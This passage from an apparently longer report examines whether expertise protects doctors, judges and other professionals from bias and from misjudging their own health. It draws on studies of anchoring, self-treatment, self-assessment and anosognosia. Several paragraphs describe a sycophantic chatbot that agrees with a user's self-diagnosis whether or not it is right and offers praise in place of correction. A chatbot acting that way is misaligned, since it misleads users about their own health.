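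### Professionals' denial of their own bias

According to interest.co.nz, 81% of the estate agents in the experiment said the listing price had no effect on their estimate, compared with 63% of people outside the trade. Requarth contrasts agents who denied the influence with students who admitted it, but these figures suggest that most of the non-professionals also wrongly denied it, though agents were somewhat more likely to do so.

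The junior lawyers who called the dice irrelevant made the subtler error of assuming that a number that should not affect a sentence would not affect it. Knowing that the number was irrelevant did not stop it from having an effect, and someone who assumes otherwise will see no need to correct for it.

After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants the scores so that each could compare their own with the other experts'. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the participants still did not see themselves as biased. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to the effect, participants typically pointed to experts whose work was different from their own, which is an example of the bias blind spot. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist, told the magazine that his colleagues treat the effect as "a problem, but it's not a problem for me."

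Their denial is understandable, because the bias is visible only in the average scores of the experts hired by each side. An expert who gives an offender a high score while working for the prosecution has no way to find out whether she would have given the same score for the defence. She can accept the finding and still reasonably doubt that it applies to her. Experts who use chatbots are in the same position. A doctor does not know what she would have concluded without the conversation.

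The 18-point difference between agents and non-professionals and the greater certainty of experienced judges suggest that expertise causes denial, but they don't establish it, because both results come from particular tasks. They do show that an expert's assurance that a chatbot has not influenced her is poor evidence that it hasn't.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that what the expert sees reliably predicts what will happen, and the expert must have learned those regularities from prompt feedback. Chess meets both conditions, because similar positions recur and a bad move soon weakens the player's game. Someone who forecasts wars has neither reliable patterns nor prompt feedback to learn from. People can feel equally sure in both situations, so confidence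 is not one of the conditions.

These conditions may explain why legal professionals resisted bias in one experiment and not in others. Lawyers see the same kinds of unclear wording repeatedly and can read how courts have resolved them. But judges get no later feedback showing whether six months was a better sentence for a shoplifter than four. Englich reports that experienced judges who read identical files reached decisions ranging from acquittal to 15 months in the shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in a rape case. An arbitrary number can influence professionals more when experience has not taught them a correct answer. This explanation remains uncertain because the experiments also differed in country and in the type of bias they tested.

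Feedback can also mislead. Estate agents eventually learn what each house sells for, but this is a less reliable test of their estimates if the listing price influences buyers as well as agents. A house listed at an inflated price will then tend to sell for more, and the sale will seem to confirm the agent's valuation.

A belief that a chatbot validates in a private conversation has the same problem in a more severe form. The doctor gets an answer within seconds, so it feels like prompt feedback. But feedback is useful only if it would have been different had she been wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her thyroid is underactive, and that the chatbot would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 80% of the time if she were wrong. Its agreement should raise her estimate only to 53%. Now suppose a blood test gives an abnormal result for 95% of people with the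 condition and 5% of people without it. An abnormal result should raise her estimate to 95%. (These numbers are invented, but the comparison holds whenever a chatbot agrees almost as readily with false beliefs as with true ones.)

Asking again adds little, because the chatbot will still tend to agree with her. If she treats each reply as a separate opinion, she could become very confident without learning anything about her thyroid. She may also get worse at judging when to trust herself, because every guess she brings to the chatbot, good or bad, seems right.

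Expertise can still help under these conditions. The doctor's first suspicion may be sound, because she learned to recognise thyroid disease from patients whose blood tests showed whether she was right. The conversation leaves that training intact but doesn't test it further, and she gained it by examining other people rather than herself.

How much protection an expert has therefore depends on the question as well as on her skill. A programmer who asks a chatbot whether her code works can run it a minute later and get the same result whatever the chatbot told her. A historian with a new explanation for the fall of an empire may wait years for a serious critic, and a judge may never learn whether a sentence was right. The historian could therefore be much easier to mislead than the programmer, even if she knows her subject equally well.

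When no quick test exists, professions often rely on disagreement. Courts hear both sides, and in Imhoff and Nickolaus's experiment the defence's demand influenced the sentences even when the prosecution had spoken first. But the results fitted best with a split in which some participants followed the prosecution and others the defence, rather than each person settling in between. The two demands balanced out across the group but did not necessarily make any one person's judgement more balanced. An expert alone with a chatbot has no group to average out her errors, and if the chatbot is sycophantic, she may not hear the other side.

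## Do doctors judge their own health better than other people do?

Judges and lawyers can learn to set aside their preferences about other people's disputes, but a doctor who feels ill has to judge her own case. Research on how doctors do this is the closest thing available to a test of the thyroid example. It offers evidence on whether medical knowledge helps doctors judge their own health, but not on how a sycophantic chatbot would affect that judgement. Most of the doctors studied were well enough to work, so the results don't extend to people whose judgement is itself impaired, such as clinicians with undetected cognitive decline.

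The available studies address this question indirectly. They record what doctors did when they were last ill, how accurately doctors rate their own skill, and how their medical care and health compare with other people's. In an ideal study, ill doctors and patients who aren't doctors would write down their own diagnoses, a doctor would examine them without seeing what they wrote, and researchers would compare the two groups.

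### How often doctors treat themselves

*Doctors' personal health care choices* (Chen, Tse and colleagues, 2008) reports a 2003 survey of all 9,570 doctors registered in Hong Kong, of whom 4,198 (44%) replied. When last ill, 64% of respondents had not consulted another doctor. That group included 1,675 doctors (40% of all respondents) who took prescription drugs they had obtained themselves. Only 31% of respondents thought they needed a personal doctor.

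The questionnaire did not ask what the illness was, so the 64% includes both colds that anyone would sit out and conditions that needed attention. It is more revealing that only 14% of those who did seek help went to a family doctor or general practitioner (GP). Among respondents who had ever consulted a colleague, nearly half said the colleague's specialty mattered most. Someone who goes straight to a hormone specialist has already decided that the problem is hormonal. Chen and colleagues take these findings as a sign that doctors diagnose themselves and then refer themselves, although they point out that many specialists in Hong Kong also provide general care.

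Many Norwegian doctors prescribe for themselves early in their careers. For *Self-prescribing among young Norwegian doctors*, Hem, Stokke and colleagues (2005) sent three questionnaires over nine years to all 631 people who graduated from the country's medical schools in 1993 and 1994. Between 62% and 67% replied each time. In both the fourth and the ninth year after graduation, about 54% had prescribed themselves medication in the previous twelve months. By the ninth year, 81% had at some point prescribed themselves antibiotics, and 12% had prescribed themselves sleeping pills.

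Much of this self-prescribing may be harmless. A doctor who renews her own contraceptive pill saves a colleague a little time, and the team could not tell which drugs another doctor had first prescribed. Sleeping pills are more worrying, because doctors who had needed treatment for a mental health problem were more likely than others to have prescribed themselves sleeping pills or sedatives, and such problems usually need more follow-up than a prescription provides.

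Doctors also put off getting care. *Primary Care Physicians' Personal and Professional Attributes Associated With Forgoing Own Care* (Cohidon, Mahler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent to 1,000 GPs, paediatricians and gynaecologists in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 503 who replied, 37% had planned to see a doctor in the previous year and then decided not to. *Doctors' experiences when treating doctor–patients* (Hutton, Kay and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 survey by the professional college for Australian GPs, in which 41% of GPs had delayed seeking care in the previous two years.

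None of these surveys included people outside medicine, who also ignore symptoms and cancel appointments. About half of the doctors contacted responded, so those with strong feelings on the subject may be over-represented. The surveys show that doctors often rely on their own judgement when they are ill, but not whether that judgement is good.

### Lack of time, embarrassment or misplaced confidence

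Surveys of doctors' behaviour tend not to distinguish between a doctor who ignores a lump because she has no free afternoon and one who examines it and wrongly decides that it is harmless. Only the second doctor's expertise has failed, so only her case bears on whether knowledge protects people from false beliefs.

The Swiss survey let doctors who had forgone care tick one or more reasons, so it can roughly separate lack of time from self-treatment. About a quarter of all respondents had forgone care because they were too busy, and about a tenth because they had treated the problem themselves. But Cohidon and colleagues offered only three reasons and a space for others, and they suspect that some doctors found it easier to blame their workload than to admit to fear or discomfort. Doctors without a GP of their own were less likely to blame their workload and more likely to say that they had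 treated the problem themselves or had not needed a consultation after all.

American doctors also rated finding time as the biggest barrier to getting care. For *A survey of health care needs of physicians*, Benkhadra, Adusumalli and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires to 592 people at a primary care conference, and 270 completed them. Of these, 61% said they tended to resort to diagnosing and treating themselves. They rated barriers from 1 (minor) to 10 (major), and finding time averaged 7.4, while confidentiality and not being able to see a doctor they knew each scored just over 5. Doctors who worked more than 60 hours a week rated their likelihood of self-diagnosis at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 5.3 among those who worked fewer than 40. This difference probably has little to do with expertise, since working longer hours doesn't make doctors more knowledgeable.

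Embarrassment matters too. More than a quarter of the Australian GPs who had delayed care said they felt uncomfortable seeing another GP. Hem and colleagues list further obstacles from earlier research, including fear of letting colleagues down, appearing weak or ignorant, and losing one's licence.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge itself encourages doctors to manage their own health without consulting a colleague. In Hong Kong, surgeons, hospital physicians and other specialists had 53% to 71% higher odds than GPs of having consulted a colleague, after adjustment for age and other characteristics. GPs know the most about everyday illness, so they may see less need for a second opinion. In Norway, however, GPs and hospital doctors prescribed for themselves equally often.

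It is hard to tell whether doctors with undiagnosed depression have failed to recognise it or are hiding it. For *Prevalence of depression and suicide ideation in Hong Kong doctors*, Ng, Chin and colleagues (2021) invited 1,607 medical graduates to take part, and 393 completed a standard screening questionnaire. Sixteen per cent scored high enough to suggest depression, but fewer than half of these reported having been diagnosed with a mood disorder. Ng and colleagues conclude that Hong Kong doctors appear to have high rates of undiagnosed depression.

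The gap may mean that many doctors failed to recognise an illness they would have spotted in a patient. But some may have known they were depressed and avoided a formal diagnosis because of the stigma, and others may not have been depressed. Ng and colleagues report that the questionnaire detects 80% of people in Hong Kong who have depression and wrongly flags 8% of those who don't. If it is equally accurate for doctors, a 16% positive rate implies that about 11% were depressed and that roughly four in ten positive results were false. These errors could account for a large part of the gap.

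Most of the obstacles that doctors describe would make a chatbot attractive. A doctor can use one at midnight, in five minutes, and without telling a colleague. A doctor who never gets round to seeing a colleague may well ask a chatbot instead, and would then depend on her own knowledge to correct any mistakes in its answers.

### How accurately doctors rate their own competence

Doctors who treat themselves first have to decide that they know enough to do so. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of their own ability with an outside measure, such as an exam, an observed procedure or a supervisor's assessment. Some studies used more than one outside measure, which gave 20 comparisons. Self-ratings had little, no or an inverse relationship with the outside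 measure in 13 of these, and a positive relationship in the other seven.

One of the 13 concerns the subject of the example. Researchers in New Zealand asked 67 GPs to rate their own knowledge of various topics, then gave them true-or-false tests on thyroid disease, diabetes and sexually transmitted disease. The correlations between rating and score were about 0.2, so differences in self-ratings accounted for only about 4% of the differences in scores. With so few participants, even this weak correlation could have been due to chance. Some GPs who did well had said they lacked knowledge, and others who did badly had said they had little or nothing to learn.

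In another study, 93 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in giving knee injections, then performed one on a model knee. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do.

Davis and colleagues report that several studies found the worst self-assessment among the least skilled and the most confident. Among 311 trainee family doctors, those in the bottom quarter on an exam were especially poor at predicting their scores. Chance and the limits of the scale explain part of this pattern. If a score depends partly on luck, the bottom quarter will include people who had a bad day, and even a sensible prediction from them will look too high. People at the bottom of a scale also have more room to overrate themselves than to underrate themselves. The knee injection result is harder to explain this way, because confidence fell as skill rose across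 the whole group.

Doctors' self-assessments were more accurate for specialised knowledge. Doctors who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox were better at telling it from other diseases in test cases. In a study of 414 paediatricians and gynaecologists, those who considered themselves skilled at recognising child sexual abuse agreed with an expert panel's interpretation of all seven cases, whereas the rest agreed on five. The self-described experts still varied widely. The count of seven positive results may be too high, because it includes a Canadian study in which the doctors who thought themselves most sensitive to patients' hidden emotions were less accurate than their colleagues at diagnosing distress.

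The review has serious weaknesses, most of which Davis and colleagues acknowledge. More than half of the studies involved trainees, many were small, and only one explicitly kept the outside assessors unaware of the doctors' self-ratings. The review also has no comparison group of laypeople, and it concerns professional skill rather than health. But it tests an ability that a self-treating doctor needs, which is judging her own competence. The proportion of poor results did not appear to vary with training or experience, which counts against the idea that doctors gradually learn the limits of their competence. The doctor in the example may know a lot about thyroid disease, but her feeling that she knows enough is weak evidence that she does.

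### Whether doctors follow medical advice

Poor self-assessment would matter less if doctors still got better care than other people. Economists have studied whether they do, partly to find out why patients so often fail to follow medical guidelines. If the cause is ignorance or confusing instructions, doctors should follow the guidelines more closely than other patients do.

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which Frakes, Gruber and Jena compared doctors in the US military with other military personnel. Comparing people who all worked for the armed forces removes some differences in circumstances, but not every difference in background or habits. As patients, the doctors were only slightly more likely to receive treatments that health-policy experts consider valuable and to avoid those they consider wasteful.

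Finkelstein and colleagues used records for Sweden's whole population from 2005 to 2016. They picked 63 guidelines about medicines, such as taking statins after a heart attack or avoiding certain sleeping pills in old age. For each guideline, they identified the people it applied to and used pharmacy records to see who had complied. The sample contained almost 5.9 million people, of whom 149,399 were doctors or had one in their close family at some point.

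People with no doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. The table shows how much lower the rate was for people with access to expertise, under each definition of access.

| Group compared by Finkelstein and colleagues | Difference in adherence (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | −8.4 | ±0.6 |
| Doctors and their close relatives | −3.8 | ±0.3 |
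| Close relatives only | −1.8 | ±0.4 |
| Doctors and their close and extended relatives | −1.6 | ±0.3 |

The closer people were to medical training, the less they followed the guidelines. Income and education are unlikely to explain this. Finkelstein and colleagues compared people of similar income, schooling, age, sex and place of residence, and the gap in adherence shrank slightly when they stopped adjusting for income and schooling. Better-off people generally follow guidelines more closely, so any remaining difference in wealth should have made doctors look more compliant. Health differences are harder to rule out, but adjusting for five serious conditions, including heart failure and diabetes, barely changed the result. Swedish patients pay little for medicines, so cost is probably not the reason either.

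Doctors and their relatives seem to choose which guidelines to ignore. The gap between their compliance and other people's was widest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. The official advice is to start with a narrow-spectrum drug, which protects the public, but an individual patient may prefer something stronger. The gap was narrowest for medicines in pregnancy, at 2.1 points. Here they departed less from the advice on drugs that pregnant women should never take than from the advice on drugs allowed when clearly necessary. But doctors and their relatives complied less than other people even where the evidence behind a guideline was strong.

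Finkelstein and colleagues leave open whether these people were right. A guideline is a rule of thumb, and a well-informed patient may have good reason to make an exception. But these people could equally have been overconfident, and the researchers cite several studies in which patients did worse when their doctors departed from prescribing guidelines. The records don't identify who wrote each prescription, so we can't tell whether a doctor prescribed for herself, persuaded a colleague or followed the colleague's advice. Even so, the records make it hard to argue that most patients fail to follow guidelines because they lack knowledge. If a company relaxed its chatbot's warnings for doctors because it assumed they already follow medical advice, that assumption would be wrong, at least in Sweden.

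### Whether doctors and their families are healthier

Doctors and their relatives nevertheless tend to have better health and healthier habits than other people. Finkelstein and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including earlier Swedish work by the economists Chen, Persson and Polyakova. A person who doesn't smoke and has a comfortable income can ignore some guidelines, such as those on antibiotics, and still be in good health.

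Better health doesn't by itself prove that medical knowledge helped. People who get into medical school may come from healthier and more prosperous families, and adjusting for income captures only some of that. Lotteries deal with this problem more convincingly. Dutch medical schools have used them to choose among applicants, so chance decided which of two similar families was more likely to produce a doctor. In *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?*, Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2022) used the lottery results to study the parents of almost 22,000 applicants.

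In their *Online Appendix to "Do doctors improve the health care of their parents?"*, Artmann and colleagues check that lottery winners and losers were alike. In one group of 5,315 applicants, 60.0% of the winners and 61.4% of the losers were women, and both averaged 18.2 years old. Any later difference between their parents would be hard to attribute to the applicants' backgrounds. The researchers conclude that informal access to medical expertise is not an important cause of differences in how long people live or how much health care they use.

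That is the strongest of these designs, but it concerns doctors' parents rather than doctors themselves. A doctor sees her father's symptoms from the outside, much as she would a patient's, and he can ignore her advice. When she is the one who is ill, she feels the symptoms herself and decides whether to act on her own judgment. The Dutch result suggests that expertise contributes less to the good health of doctors' families than one might assume, and it would be unwise to treat doctors' own good health as proof that they diagnose themselves well.

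### What a second doctor adds

In an ordinary consultation, the patient describes what is wrong and the doctor decides what else to ask. A patient who is convinced she has thyroid disease will mention feeling cold, and the doctor may ask whether she snores, which can be a sign of sleep apnoea. When a doctor diagnoses herself, she does both jobs. If she never thinks of sleep apnoea, she won't ask herself about snoring or notice that she has left it out.

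According to Chen and colleagues, medical associations in 2008 accepted self-treatment for minor ailments and emergencies but advised against it in most other circumstances, because doctors who treat themselves may lose their clinical judgement and objectivity. The Medical Council of Hong Kong wrote, in guidance on sick-leave certificates, that "a doctor cannot be his own patient". Hem and colleagues add that self-treatment can delay a diagnosis, but they describe addiction as the main concern about self-prescribing. The rules reflect caution about several dangers, so they don't prove that doctors usually misdiagnose themselves.

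A second doctor helps most when she reaches her own conclusion. Suppose that the first doctor would miss the right diagnosis in 20 cases out of 100, that a colleague working independently would also miss it a fifth of the time, and that a test settles the matter whenever they disagree. Together they would miss it in only 4 cases. But if the colleague simply accepted the first doctor's opinion half the time, they would miss it in 12. (These numbers are invented.)

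Such deference does seem to happen. Hutton and colleagues reviewed 48 articles about doctors who treat other doctors. The articles describe doctors who felt intimidated, accepted the patient's own diagnosis, or assumed the patient would mention anything relevant. Some skipped questions about alcohol, sex or mental health for fear of causing offence, and some left out intimate examinations. Doctors who are patients may also leave out information, deliberately or not, to avoid a diagnosis they don't want.

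Only 12 of the 48 articles were research studies, and 11 of those relied on interviews or focus groups, so nobody knows how common this is. The one quantitative study found the opposite tendency, as 42% of primary care doctors said they would order more tests for a fellow doctor. In a set of interviews, cancer specialists said they ordered the same tests for doctors as for other patients. Anxiety about treating a colleague could plausibly lead to either too much testing or too little, but extra tests don't replace questions about drinking or low mood that the treating doctor was too embarrassed to ask.

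Eighteen of the articles offer advice, nearly all of it based on experience rather than research. Most of it amounts to treating a doctor like any other patient. A colleague who followed it would ask the doctor in the example about her sleep and mood, and would order the usual blood tests no matter how sure she was about her thyroid.

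## Can expertise preserve insight when illness impairs judgement?

A second doctor can help most when the first is too ill to notice anything is wrong. The doctor with the thyroid complaint could still reconsider her diagnosis if a colleague asked how she was sleeping. But some strokes, dementias and psychotic illnesses damage the abilities people use to reconsider. This can cause anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own illness. Research on anosognosia did not involve chatbots and rarely involved experts, so it bears only indirectly on expert users. But it does show what people need besides knowledge to recognise their own illness.

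### Patients who did not know they were paralysed

In 1899 the Austrian psychiatrist Gabriel Anton described three patients, two deaf and one blind, who did not seem to realise that they were. *Blind to Their Blindness* (Phelps, 2014) recounts that the blind woman lost her sight completely within a month of entering Anton's clinic. She admitted only that her sight was not as good as before, because "one sees better in youth".

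In 1914 the French neurologist Joseph Babinski reported two patients who had lost the use of their left side, apparently after strokes. Both recognised their families and could hold a normal conversation. When Babinski repeatedly asked one of them to raise her paralysed arm, she finally answered, "There, it's done," although the arm had not moved. He coined the word "anosognosia" from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease".

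A patient with several disabilities may deny one and fully accept the others, according to Gainotti (2026) in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*. Unawareness also varies in depth. Some patients cannot grasp that they have a disability at all, while others recognise it once it causes a problem.

### How the brain could miss a failed movement

Most current theories of anosognosia for paralysis start from how the brain controls ordinary movement. When a healthy woman raises her arm, her brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts what the movement will look and feel like. It then compares this prediction with the signals that come back from her eyes and arm. If the difference is small, her brain adjusts the movement without her noticing, but she becomes aware of a large difference, so she knows at once when someone is holding her arm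 down. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* calls the mechanism that makes this comparison a comparator.

Suppose a stroke paralyses her left arm and also damages the comparator. When she decides to raise the arm, her brain plans the movement and predicts the result as usual. The arm stays still, but the damaged comparator does not detect the mismatch, so she experiences the predicted movement as a real one. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* describes evidence that such patients still plan movements with the paralysed limb. If this account is right, Babinski's patient was honestly reporting what she had experienced.

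Gainotti notes that these patients still deny the weakness when someone shows them the limb on their right. Their denial therefore can't be explained only by the fact that many of them ignore the left side of space. They must also be failing to revise a belief when the evidence is in front of them. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, an experiment with 26 stroke patients, tested the idea that they give the wrong relative weight to their existing beliefs and the evidence of their senses. A woman who has raised her arm successfully for 60 years may find it easier to believe that the arm is tired than that it no longer works.

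### Denial as a defence

Babinski suspected that some patients were protecting themselves, because they had dreaded paralysis for years and now seemed unconcerned by it. In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and R. L. Kahn developed this idea, arguing that everyone has a motive to deny illness and that anosognosia is an unconscious defence against a catastrophe. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how they tested this by asking relatives and close associates what each stroke patient had been like before. Patients with anosognosia had relied on denial more often than patients who knew about their paralysis. However, the relatives were asked after the stroke, and the patient's current behaviour may have influenced their memories.

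In a case from a podcast by Kean (2022), *When the Brain Deceives Itself*, a neurologist asked a woman who could not lift her arm how well she could catch a beach ball, and she rated her ability at eight out of ten. He then asked how well he could catch it if he had her condition, and she said two. She seems to have known what the condition does to people without applying that knowledge to herself. Gainotti describes another patient who became more aware of his paralysis by watching himself on video, but found this so distressing that he later tried to avoid the treatment.

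Denial alone doesn't easily explain why anosognosia is more common after damage to the right side of the brain. That damage paralyses the left arm, and most people would be at least as upset to lose the use of their right arm. Strokes on the left side often impair language, which makes unawareness harder to detect, so the true difference may be smaller than it looks. But the difference also appears when doctors temporarily anaesthetise one half of the brain at a time, and Gainotti concludes that it is real. He favours a combined explanation, in which the damage impairs the patient's ability to cope with distress and so makes the truth unbearable.

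### Knowing the description and noticing the illness

Suppose the patient is a neurologist. She knows that a stroke on the right side of the brain can paralyse the left arm and leave the patient unaware of the paralysis. To diagnose herself, she has to combine this rule with the observation that her own left arm has just failed to move. Her training supplies the rule, but the observation must come from the system that the stroke has damaged, and knowing how that system works does not repair it.

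Her knowledge might not help if the cause were denial, either. She could blame the weakness on a trapped nerve, and would sound more convincing than a layperson. The woman with the beach ball answered correctly about the neurologist but wrongly about herself. An expert could likewise judge other people's symptoms very well and still misjudge her own.

Expertise might still help someone interpret evidence from outside. Gainotti cites a review of treatments which found that correcting patients' errors and letting them observe themselves produced the more lasting improvements. Video lets a patient judge her own arm as she would somebody else's. A neurologist might well recognise what she saw sooner than other patients would, although this is a guess. Gainotti also reports that critical comments such as "This is wrong" improved patients' awareness of their paralysis, while praise such as "Well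 performed" had no effect. A sycophantic chatbot mostly offers praise, and in a text conversation its only information about the arm comes from the patient.

### How common anosognosia is

Estimates differ widely between illnesses and between studies of the same illness. Figures for neurological conditions appear in two recent reviews, *The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) and *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues, 2025). For schizophrenia, researchers usually measure insight, which in psychiatry means recognising that one is ill, that one's symptoms are part of the illness, and that treatment may be needed. *Insight into schizophrenia* reports that lack of insight was the most common symptom in two major international studies. *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia*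 gives figures for a sample of 67 patients.

| Condition | Share with impaired awareness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recent stroke with weakness on one side | 10–18% | Hulbig |
| Mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease | 20–30% | Hulbig |
| Alzheimer's dementia | 20–80% | Gallingani and colleagues |
| Frontotemporal dementia | up to 75% | Gallingani and colleagues |
| Schizophrenia (67 patients) | 69% | *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia* |

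Much of the variation comes from how severe an impairment must be before researchers count it. In the schizophrenia sample, 7 patients had no impairment of insight, 14 had minimal impairment, 25 had mild and 21 had moderate. The researchers counted the mild and moderate groups, which gives 69%. Counting only the moderate group would have given 31%, and counting all three impaired groups would have given 90%.

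Researchers also measure awareness in different ways. A clinician may rate the patient after an interview. Researchers may compare the patient's and a relative's answers to the same questions about the patient's abilities, or ask patients to estimate their score on a test before taking it. Gallingani and colleagues report no consensus on which method is most accurate. Awareness also generally declines as dementia progresses, though some studies found no change.

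### Education, intelligence and insight

If knowledge and ability protected insight, patients with more education or higher intelligence should be more aware of their illness. Researchers have looked for this pattern in dementia by studying cognitive reserve, the resilience to brain disease that some people seem to gain from education, demanding work or literacy.

*Cognitive Reserve and the Relationship Between Depressive Symptoms and Awareness of Deficits* studied 66 people with mild or questionable dementia. The researchers estimated reserve from how well patients could read single words, a good indicator of verbal intelligence before the illness. They measured unawareness by comparing each patient's account of everyday difficulties with a relative's or friend's. After adjusting for dementia severity, reserve explained 8% of the differences in awareness.

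This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. If reserve and awareness both follow bell curves, about 59% of patients with above-average reserve would have above-average awareness, compared with 41% of the rest. That is a real advantage, but many patients with above-average reserve would still have below-average awareness.

Two smaller studies found no such advantage. *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (Zilli and Damasceno, 2007) found no correlation between awareness and education in 21 patients. *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients* (Satler and Tomaz, 2013) also tested 21 patients and found that vocabulary, its measure of intelligence before the illness, did not significantly predict awareness. But a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be statistically significant in a group of 21, so both studies could easily have missed one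 of 0.28. Their patients also averaged only five to seven years of education, so they are a poor guide to doctors.

The cognitive reserve study also found that relatives' and friends' ratings of the patients' difficulties corresponded modestly with the patients' scores on a cognitive test, while the patients' own ratings had no relationship with those scores. A chatbot usually has only the patient's account. A patient who tells it that her memory is fine and her colleagues are exaggerating has given it the less accurate account, however clearly she writes.

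In psychosis, insight is even more weakly related to mental ability. *Insight and neurocognition in psychosis*, a meta-analysis of 69 studies with 5,127 patients, found correlations of 0.13 to 0.16 between insight and measures of ability including IQ, memory and planning. At a correlation of 0.16, about 55% of patients with above-average ability would have above-average insight. *Relationship of poor insight to neurocognition, social cognition, and psychiatric symptoms* (2020) combined 123 studies of 14,932 patients with schizophrenia and found correlations of −0.04 to −0.13 between poor insight and six kinds of mental ability. Poor insight was more strongly correlated with delusions and hallucinations (0.28) and with the ability to understand other people's minds (−0.23).

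In the sample of 67 patients with schizophrenia, those with impaired insight scored higher on an intelligence test than those with good insight, averaging 102.6 compared with 96.0. The difference was only just statistically significant and became borderline in a further analysis, so it may be due to chance. But it does not support the idea that intelligence helps patients recognise their own delusions.

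IQ and schooling are only rough substitutes for a psychiatrist's knowledge of schizophrenia. Psychoeducation, which teaches patients about their own illness, is a closer one. *Insight in schizophrenia is associated with psychoeducation and social support* (Gundogmus, Gerretsen and colleagues, 2023) found that Turkish patients who had received psychoeducation tended to have better insight. The teaching may have improved their insight, but people who already accept that they are ill are probably also more willing to be taught about it. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to compare ill psychiatrists with equally ill patients who had no medical training.

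### Screening older doctors

Cognitive tests of older hospital staff provide some evidence about experts. In 2016, Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut began requiring clinicians aged 70 and over to take cognitive tests to renew their right to practise there. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reported results for the first 141 people tested, of whom 125 were physicians. Eighteen (12.7%) had deficits likely to impair their ability to practise independently.

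None of the 141 older clinicians tested at Yale had previously been reported for performance problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Yale required cognitive testing for older physicians* (2020). They took 16 short tests, which Yale keeps secret so nobody can prepare. Fifty-seven per cent did well enough to wait two years for their next test, and about a quarter had minor abnormalities and had to return after one year. Of the 18 with serious deficits, six retired and 12 agreed to work under close supervision, The Hospitalist reports.

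These results show that experienced clinicians can decline considerably without their colleagues reporting it. They are weaker evidence that the clinicians themselves didn't know, because the programme tested their thinking and not their insight. Some of the 18 may have noticed that they were slipping and hoped to pass anyway.

People who run such programmes believe that lack of awareness is common. In KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup*, Rocco Orlando of Hartford HealthCare, another Connecticut hospital group, says that doctors often insist they will know when it is time to stop. "It turns out not to be true," he adds. The article also describes a 78-year-old cancer surgeon whose colleagues noticed that he hesitated during operations and needed prompting. He agreed to an assessment only after his chief of surgery refused to renew his credentials without one, and the tests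 found mild cognitive impairment. The head of the assessment programme said that the surgeon had kept "a lifetime of knowledge", and he went on seeing patients in the clinic. Although his colleagues were the ones who raised concerns, he may have resisted assessment because he feared for his job, so the case does not prove that he was unaware of his impairment.

Other hospitals' figures vary for the same reason that estimates of anosognosia do. Hartford found some degree of cognitive impairment in 14.4% of 160 clinicians, but that figure included milder problems than Yale's 12.7%. At the University of Virginia, screening about 200 older clinicians led to a significant change in practice for only four. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* cites an estimate that as many as 28% of American physicians aged 70 and over with active licences have mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

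Screening can't measure how many doctors recognise their own decline, because those who do may retire before anyone tests them. KFF Health News reports that a substantial number of older doctors retire rather than undergo a compulsory assessment. Some probably suspect a problem, while others may resent the test. If self-aware doctors tend to leave early, screening those who remain will underestimate the profession's self-awareness.

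Compulsory testing also burdens the majority who are well. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued Yale New Haven in 2020 for age and disability discrimination, and several other organisations then paused or closed their testing programmes. A federal court cleared the case for trial in October 2026 (Colvin, *Yale New Haven Hospital can’t ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test*, 2026). Both sides had asked the judge to decide it without a trial (Employment Practices Solutions, *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed*, 2026). The dispute is about whether a hospital may single out older doctors, so a ruling against Yale would not mean that impaired doctors can detect their own impairment.

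### Justice Douglas and the limits of single cases

William O. Douglas, a justice of the US Supreme Court, had a stroke in December 1974. It paralysed his left side, and he still could not walk after months of rehabilitation. Kean recounts that Douglas returned to work in March 1975 and told reporters that he had merely tripped. He challenged them to go hiking and said he had been kicking 40-yard field goals that morning. He slept through hearings and confused the facts of important cases, and the other justices secretly agreed not to let his vote decide any case. They forced him to resign in November, but he kept coming to work and trying to vote.

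Douglas had spent decades weighing evidence, but this apparently did not help him weigh the evidence about himself. He was an expert in law, not neurology, so his case is weak evidence about whether medical knowledge helps. He also may not have believed everything he said. He did not want a Republican president to choose his successor, which gave him a reason to hide his condition, and some of his boasts may have been jokes. His efforts to vote after he resigned are harder to explain as tactics.

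A single case like this can disprove the claim that skilled judgement always survives brain damage, but it can't show how often skilled people lose insight or whether they lose it less often than others. Famous cases are also a biased sample. If Douglas had noticed his symptoms, accepted his doctors' advice and retired, there would have been little to write about. The same is true of a psychiatrist who recognises the first signs of her own mania and asks a colleague for help. Such people are therefore probably more common than published stories suggest.

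### When disagreement becomes a symptom

A psychiatric diagnosis is easier to dispute than a paralysed arm, which anyone can see has not moved. In the 1990s the psychologist Xavier Amador began to apply the neurological term "anosognosia" to people with psychotic symptoms who did not believe they were ill. The psychiatrist Sandra Steingard, writing for Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, objects that borrowing the term makes the idea sound better established than it is.

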